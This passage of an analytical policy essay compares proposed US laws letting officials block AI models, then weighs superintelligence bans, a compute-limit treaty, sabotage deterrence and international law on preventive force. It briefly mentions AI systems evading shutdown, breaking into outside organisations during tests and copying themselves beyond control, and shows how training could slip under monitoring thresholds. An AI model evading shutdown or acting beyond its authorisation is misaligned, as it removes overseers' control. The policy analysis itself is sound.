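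This power is weaker than the aviation-style approval Amodei had proposed, because under this draft a developer could release its model unless a judge stopped it.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these rules, since it would be one of the few companies they cover and Commerce had shut down two of its models without going to a judge. A high damage threshold also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, developers could pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again may be lenient. The requirement to persuade a judge is easier to defend, because it would protect Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. Congress should get independent advice on the threshold and on who chooses the evaluators.

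Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that, under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. The government could also block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

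Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in government testing facilities and get federal approval before release. Inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown.

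Jayapal models her framework on the oversight of national banks, which get their charters from a federal agency, but under her framework Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. American states once chartered companies individually by statute, and largely abandoned the practice in the nineteenth century, partly because it encouraged favouritism and bribery. A company that Congress refused would also have trouble challenging the decision, since a court cannot order legislators to pass a charter.

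Another proposal would give an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model before release. This would let the board find dangers, but it could block the release only if the law also let it refuse approval or go to court.

| Proposal | Who decides | Ground and proof | Hearing | How long | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination, then a written finding | Before the order unless the risk is too urgent; a further hearing afterwards | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | District court in Washington, after a final order |
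| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident that has already occurred; no standard of proof | Written petition after the order | No limit | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of catastrophe; Commerce presents evidence | Before a judge | Not public | Not public |
| Senate draft | Undecided | A model that the government considers unsafe | Undecided | Undecided | Company may challenge the block |
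| Jayapal's framework | Congress or a new authority for companies; federal approval for high-risk systems | Company must demonstrate safety | No bill text yet | Charter lasts ten years | No bill text yet |

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think its emergency power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it did no harm, but the government could act only on large events.

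The damage threshold also does not account for probability. A 90% chance of a $900 million attack would fall below it despite an expected loss of $810 million, while a 5% chance of a $2 billion attack might qualify with an expected loss of only $100 million. A Secretary worried about a serious but smaller danger would have to leave the model alone or exaggerate the risk. Allowing the Secretary to require better safeguards at a lower threshold would add a third option.

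### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on 8 March. On 1 March its outside evaluator finds that the model can give a moderately skilled criminal serious help in attacking hospital networks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the case might proceed like this:

1. The evaluator concludes that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. It must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).
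2. On 5 March the Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond or fix the problem. The developer could add a filter or agree to wait.
3. If the developer does neither, he serves a provisional order on 7 March. The order must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. It lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, but does so at once. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 6 April. He has to disclose all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
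5. If he upholds the order, he can issue a final one for 90 days. The developer can then challenge it in court.

The developer could therefore lose about a month of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary who issued the order, or an officer he chose, would conduct the first hearing. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a deferential standard.

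The evaluator's finding might not meet the legal test. The Secretary would need to connect the model's help to a possible attack with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and the bill does not define "cyber weapon". The developer might also argue that rival models already give the same help. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way, but the argument would be weaker under this bill, which excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Without that limit, every developer could point to its rivals, and nobody could restrict any of their models. But restricting one model while similar models stay on sale would prevent little harm. Congress could require the Secretary to treat similar models alike or explain why he had not.

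The Secretary could block only particular users or uses rather than shut the model down completely, or he could keep the order in force only until the developer added a specified safeguard. The bill does not expressly require him to choose the mildest adequate measure, but it does require him to rescind any part of the order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe, which should have a similar effect if the courts enforce it.

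The AI Kill Switch Act would not let Homeland Security act on the evaluator's finding, because no incident had occurred outside testing. The developer could release the model on 8 March as planned. If criminals then used it to cause $150 million in damage, and the company met the revenue threshold, the Secretary could probably order a shutdown. The developer would have to obey while it appealed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. It could reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to specify what would end it.

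Anthropic's draft would have Commerce take the evaluator's report to a judge. Under ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, without first hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the draft keeps those rules, Commerce could stop the release in time and the developer would soon get a full hearing.

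### When the hearing must come first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and this also protects companies. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia wanted to suspend the driving licence of an uninsured clergyman after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car. He needed to drive to serve three rural communities. Georgia offered him a hearing, but its officials would not consider whether he was at fault.

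The Supreme Court ruled for the clergyman. A licence that someone already holds can be essential to earning a living, so except in emergencies the state must hold a hearing before taking it. The hearing had to address whether a court was reasonably likely to find him liable, since the suspension was meant to secure payment of any damages he owed. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to contest how dangerous its model is, not just whether an alarming test took place.

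Courts decide how much procedure is necessary by using three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it.
3. The public interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports, and he could get a full hearing only afterwards. The Court found this procedure sufficient because the benefits did not depend on financial need, the reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision, and he would receive back pay if he won.

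An emergency halt might put a start-up with one product out of business, while OpenAI could keep selling its other models. Neither would get anything like Eldridge's back pay, because the emergency provisions of the two House bills don't compensate developers or their customers for a mistaken order. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down.

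The risk of error is also higher than it was for Eldridge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to apply the department's testing methods before issuing a final order, but only if the department has published any. Even a short hearing would catch some mistakes. For example, the developer could show that the testers had used a version of the model without its normal filters.

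The public interest in acting immediately depends on when officials find the danger. If they find it before release and the developer agrees to wait, there is no emergency and no reason to postpone the hearing. If the developer refuses, or is about to publish open weights, officials have good reason to block the model before holding a hearing. The same is true if criminals are already using a released model, but by then customers may depend on it, so a quick hearing after the block matters even more.

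The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy these requirements. It normally gives the developer notice and a chance to respond before the order, then a full hearing and a decision within 40 days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court let bank regulators suspend an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, although he might have to wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already considered the evidence independently and found grounds to charge him. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator's report could provide that independent review, but the Secretary could act without one. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because its orders can last indefinitely and the Secretary can reject a petition by ignoring it.

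Due process gives much less protection to a company seeking its first charter under Jayapal's framework. Courts usually treat a permit as property only if the applicant is legally entitled to it, for instance because officials must grant it to everyone who meets set conditions. If Congress could refuse a charter for any reason, a new company would have little basis for a due process claim.

### Licensing and free speech

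Developers could also argue that a licensing law violates the First Amendment. American courts presume that a law requiring permission to publish is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship scheme because a cinema owner who was refused approval had to start a lawsuit himself, with no assurance of a prompt decision. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film is unlawful.

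This argument works only if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code restrained a programmer's speech, though the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Both courts reasoned that programmers use code to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the analogy to source code is fairly weak. The model's answers look much more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

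Even if a model is partly speech, the government can regulate what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The code expressed ideas, but the ban targeted its function. A court would probably view a model's ability to break into computers the same way. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus would be a harder case, because they cause harm only when a person reads and follows them.

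The bills differ in how well they would survive if a court applied *Freedman*. Anthropic's draft is the safest because the government would have to go to a judge before it could block a model. Jayapal's framework is the most vulnerable because it requires approval for every high-risk system, and vague criteria could let officials reject a model over the opinions in its output. The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted the law but thought its own order violated free speech might have to wait for a final order before suing. Congress could avoid this by letting courts hear such claims immediately.

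### Capture, political use, delay and moving abroad

Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, and they help write the standards, so the rules could protect them from smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by requiring continuous outside evaluation only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a handful of companies would then be the evaluators' main customers, which could compromise the evaluators' independence. The bill therefore lets the government revoke an evaluator's licence and requires a yearly report on whether evaluators remain independent. It also lets officials raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train could stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

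Both companies and their critics worry that the power to block models could be used politically. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, would have to consult a technical official, but he would appoint that official and could ignore the advice. However, he would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The bill would also stop any other official, including the President, from restricting a model by other means because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still issue some orders like the one against Fable 5 by citing foreign espionage instead, as Lutnick did. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

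Favouritism can also mean leaving a dangerous model alone. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section requires reports on the orders the Secretary issues, but it doesn't require an explanation when an evaluator warns of a catastrophe and the Secretary does nothing. A confidential report to Congress on each decision not to act would remedy this with little extra work.

Delay is a bigger concern with routine approval than with an emergency power, which affects only the few models that officials try to stop. A 45-day review would take up about a quarter of a six-month release cycle, but it would add less delay if it overlapped with the developer's own testing, as the 30 days of access under the current voluntary framework can. As another safeguard, a 2024 Senate bill would have paired a mandatory 90-day review with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would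 establish an AI safety office in Commerce*. Officials would have had to justify a refusal, although the presumption is risky if the agency has too few testers to finish on time.

Restrictions could also push developers and customers abroad. In August, five Democratic senators warned that sudden, unexplained limits on American models would lead customers to adopt Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. But they were criticising the lack of a statute, and they wanted Congress to write public rules that companies could plan around. A developer that moved abroad would still be subject to the FRONTIER Act as long as it kept selling to Americans, but the law would do little about a foreign model with open weights.

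### Prospects in the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The original would override state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, whether weaker or stronger.

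Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Jayapal had not turned her framework into a bill by late November, and Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft when Baker Botts described it that month. On 19 November, another group of House members announced a plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Other members want to ban superintelligence. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

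Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need some Republican votes to end debate on most bills and many more to override a veto. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies.

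## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the use of force to uphold them

The bills that would let officials block a model all apply to models that have already been built. Other legislators and researchers want to ban superintelligence, a class of systems that does not exist yet. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring also apply in advance, but they cover practices that are already possible.

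### What the proposals would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) quotes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

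The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The text published with the Statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed all humans at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would meet only the first definition.

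The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the ban could be lifted if the two conditions were met. But no developer can meet them alone, and the Statement leaves open who would decide whether a consensus exists.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since someone can want regulation and still want the United States to build it first.

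Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. By the day of introduction, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

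The bill also forbids systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these signs as evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban might already cover some existing models, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside organisations during tests.

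The proposed pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

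Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to an unofficial summary by CongressDocket. Two sets of legislators worried about similar dangers have chosen thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

Neither the American nor the British government supports a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills to ban superintelligence in both countries reflect fears that powerful systems will escape human control (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

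Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may not have meant what Sanders wants to ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's sponsors, urged Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda.

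### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

A national ban would leave other countries free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would try to bring in every other country. It would work as follows:

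1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
2. Governments find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored data centre.
3. Inspectors check that the chips in these centres only run existing models or carry out permitted training.
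4. Governments forbid research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars remain legal.
5. The coalition restricts chip exports to countries that stay out. If a country works towards superintelligence anyway, members start with diplomacy and sanctions and may escalate.

The proposal defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but none of these limits depends on anyone recognising such a system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the training limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

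Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. With a loss that large, the expected-harm inequality would justify almost any burden, so the argument depends on whether the 10% is credible and how much of the risk the agreement would remove. The estimate comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, for example, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Such surveys show that the worry is common among specialists, but there are no past cases of superintelligence against which to check their guesses.

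The agreement might last for decades. The conditions for ending it could include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which the agreement would forbid. If they are right, success with weaker models would be poor evidence that superintelligence was safe, and governments would eventually have to risk lifting the ban or keep it forever.

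### A threshold that catches too much and too little

A ban on superintelligence has to apply before there is proof that a system will escape human control, because the first proof might be the escape itself. The ban therefore has to restrict something measurable, such as computation, which is only a rough proxy for danger.

Suppose a university in Kenya wants to train a general-purpose model that is fluent in Swahili but otherwise no more capable than DeepSeek-R1, and that training it would take 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a dangerous model would take 10<sup>25</sup>, the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would stop both, although the university's model would add almost nothing to what anyone can already download.

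Suppose research continues despite the restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, the dangerous model would need 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is below the prohibited level. Training it would still require approval, but someone evading the rules would not seek it. If each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them could train the model in about nine months, and the rules do not require monitoring for a cluster of that size.

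Governments could respond by making every limit 27 times stricter. That would catch the dangerous model again, but it would also forbid the university's model, which by then would need only 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and would otherwise have been legal with approval. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to less than one, so inspectors would have to monitor everyone who owns even a single H100.

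The example leaves out practical obstacles such as the memory a large model needs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters for this reason. But he also cites estimates that efficiency improves by as much as 60 times a year. At that rate, the dangerous model would need fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about seven months.

### Checking what researchers do

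The agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips, although Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions are hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers made about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Experiments that small would escape the agreement's limits on chips and on training. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

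Inspectors would have to rely largely on people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models, few enough to interview regularly. He lists 28 possible mechanisms, several of which already exist in other fields. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and resident inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection at short notice, though none ever has. Some of Scher's suggestions are weaker, such as polygraphs, which he acknowledges scientists have not shown to be reliable.

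He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it by 90–99%, but calls this figure speculative. Prison is a poor deterrent for the people who may matter most, scientists whose own government has hired them for a secret project. These scientists would still need to run large tests, which are easier to detect, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

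These measures would heavily burden researchers who aren't suspected of anything. They might have monitoring software on their computers and need permission to publish. If AI systems take over most of the research, states could monitor those systems with fewer privacy objections, but copies of software are much harder to find than scientists.

Barnett argues that governments should prepare now because they could lose the ability to impose a ban. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

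Nobody knows when restraint would become impossible, so Barnett recommends modest precautions. Governments could require chips to report their location, keep chipmaking in a few places, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. These measures do not ban any model and would also help enforce a licensing law, so they are much easier to justify today than the treaty. They also give governments more power to monitor how people use computers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse such powers, but think that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

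### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that does not require a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They doubted that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and states could not verify compliance.

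Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state about to gain overwhelming power through AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If each state expects this, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the major powers were already more or less in this position. They recommended making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

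The lower steps, such as corrupting a training run, can allow more time for negotiation without killing anyone. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed uranium enrichment without starting a war. But it did not end the programme, and Iran later built better centrifuges.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in the most important respect, which is when a government must act and on what evidence. A government usually knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, and it threatens to retaliate afterwards. To stop a rival from building superintelligence, it would have to act before any harm had occurred, based on an estimate of what a partly trained model will be able to do. If it strikes early, it may be attacking an ordinary commercial product, but by the time the evidence is clear, the developer may already have copied the weights to other sites, and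 bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but not the model.

The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their chips in bunkers or military bases, which would make a verified treaty harder to reach. If sabotage takes down a power grid during a crisis, the government may mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger war. A state that has fallen behind commercially could also call a rival's best model a bid for dominance.

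Barnett says enforcement might require military force in extreme cases, and worries that leaders might be unwilling to use it. They would have good reason to hesitate if the target belonged to a nuclear power. Deterrence would therefore work best against weaker states, but the United States and China are the most likely to build superintelligence.

### The *Caroline* test

In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels against British rule. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that necessity required. Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

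Lawyers still use Webster's words to decide when a state may strike first. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force but preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and scholars conclude that a victim must wait for the attack to begin. Others allow pre-emptive force against an imminent attack, such as a strike on missiles that an enemy is fuelling for launch. Far fewer accept preventive war, which aims to stop a threat that might develop later. "Pre-emptive" therefore has a narrower meaning in the law of war than in the phrase "pre-emptive exclusion", and a ban on superintelligence would count as preventive in the legal sense.

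Suppose a country is eight months from finishing a training run that its rival thinks will produce superintelligence, and the rival bombs the data centre. Training a model is not an armed attack, and none is imminent. The rival had eight months to deliberate, negotiate, impose sanctions or ask for an inspection. The strike therefore fails Webster's test and is plainly preventive. Bombing a commercial data centre would also raise a problem under the laws of war, which protect civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action.

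A strike might be lawful if AI agents running in a known data centre were already shutting down a neighbouring country's hospitals and power stations, and the host government refused to disconnect them. Harm on that scale could amount to an armed attack. If nothing else would stop it in time, the neighbour could argue that it had no choice of means. But the agents may have copied themselves elsewhere by then, so force is least likely to work at the stage when international law comes closest to allowing it.

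Supporters of an early strike could answer that a threat should count as imminent when a state has its last chance to prevent the harm, however distant the harm itself is. Some governments and lawyers have defended a similar reading for terrorism. It has some appeal with superintelligence, because a state that waited for the attack might be helpless. But Barnett's own argument counts against it. If nobody can identify the point of no return, a government could claim in any month that this was its last chance, and the imminence requirement would not restrain anyone.

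The best-known precedent is discouraging. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon in later years. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Some historians believe it led Iraq to start a larger and better hidden weapons programme.

The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace even when no attack is imminent. This would be the proper route for a preventive strike, since other states could examine the evidence before it happened. But the United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not act against either. A treaty would not solve this problem, because it generally cannot bind a state that has not joined.

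Covert sabotage is harder to classify. States disagree about whether a cyberattack that only corrupts data is a use of force. If it is not, Webster's test may not apply, though the attack could still violate the other state's sovereignty. Sabotaging a power station would be much closer to bombing.

### Who may forbid it for everyone

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute points out that AI developers never asked humanity whether it accepts the risk. One signatory of the Statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will share the dangers of superintelligence but not the benefits. This lack of consent is a strong argument against letting a few companies decide, but a weaker one for a particular ban, since a ban also imposes losses on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived to see a cure.

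If the danger is real, imposing a ban is less serious than imposing a risk of extinction, because people can lift a ban but nobody can reverse extinction. That is a better argument for a temporary ban with regular review than for a permanent one like Sanders and Casar's. A poll of Americans cannot establish the consent of people in India or Nigeria, and requiring unanimity would let any one country block a decision indefinitely. A treaty ratified by most of the world's governments would have a better claim to represent humanity than a decision by a company's board or a single legislature, though some of those governments do not answer to voters either.

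Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China govern the agreement at first, with room for other powerful states. They defend this as realistic, and a smaller council could change the thresholds faster. But those two countries already have the best models and could keep using them, while everyone else would lose the right to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance. To make up for it, the other states were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and efforts by the nuclear powers to disarm.

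Under Nozick's principle, the people whom a ban protects would owe compensation to those it seriously disadvantages. Nobody can compensate a patient for a medicine that superintelligence might have discovered, because nobody can identify the patient or the medicine. Governments could instead fund narrow AI for medical research, which the agreement would permit, and give poorer countries access to existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to encourage countries to join. The Kenyan university could then adapt an existing model to Swahili instead of training its own, probably with far fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations and without needing anyone's approval.
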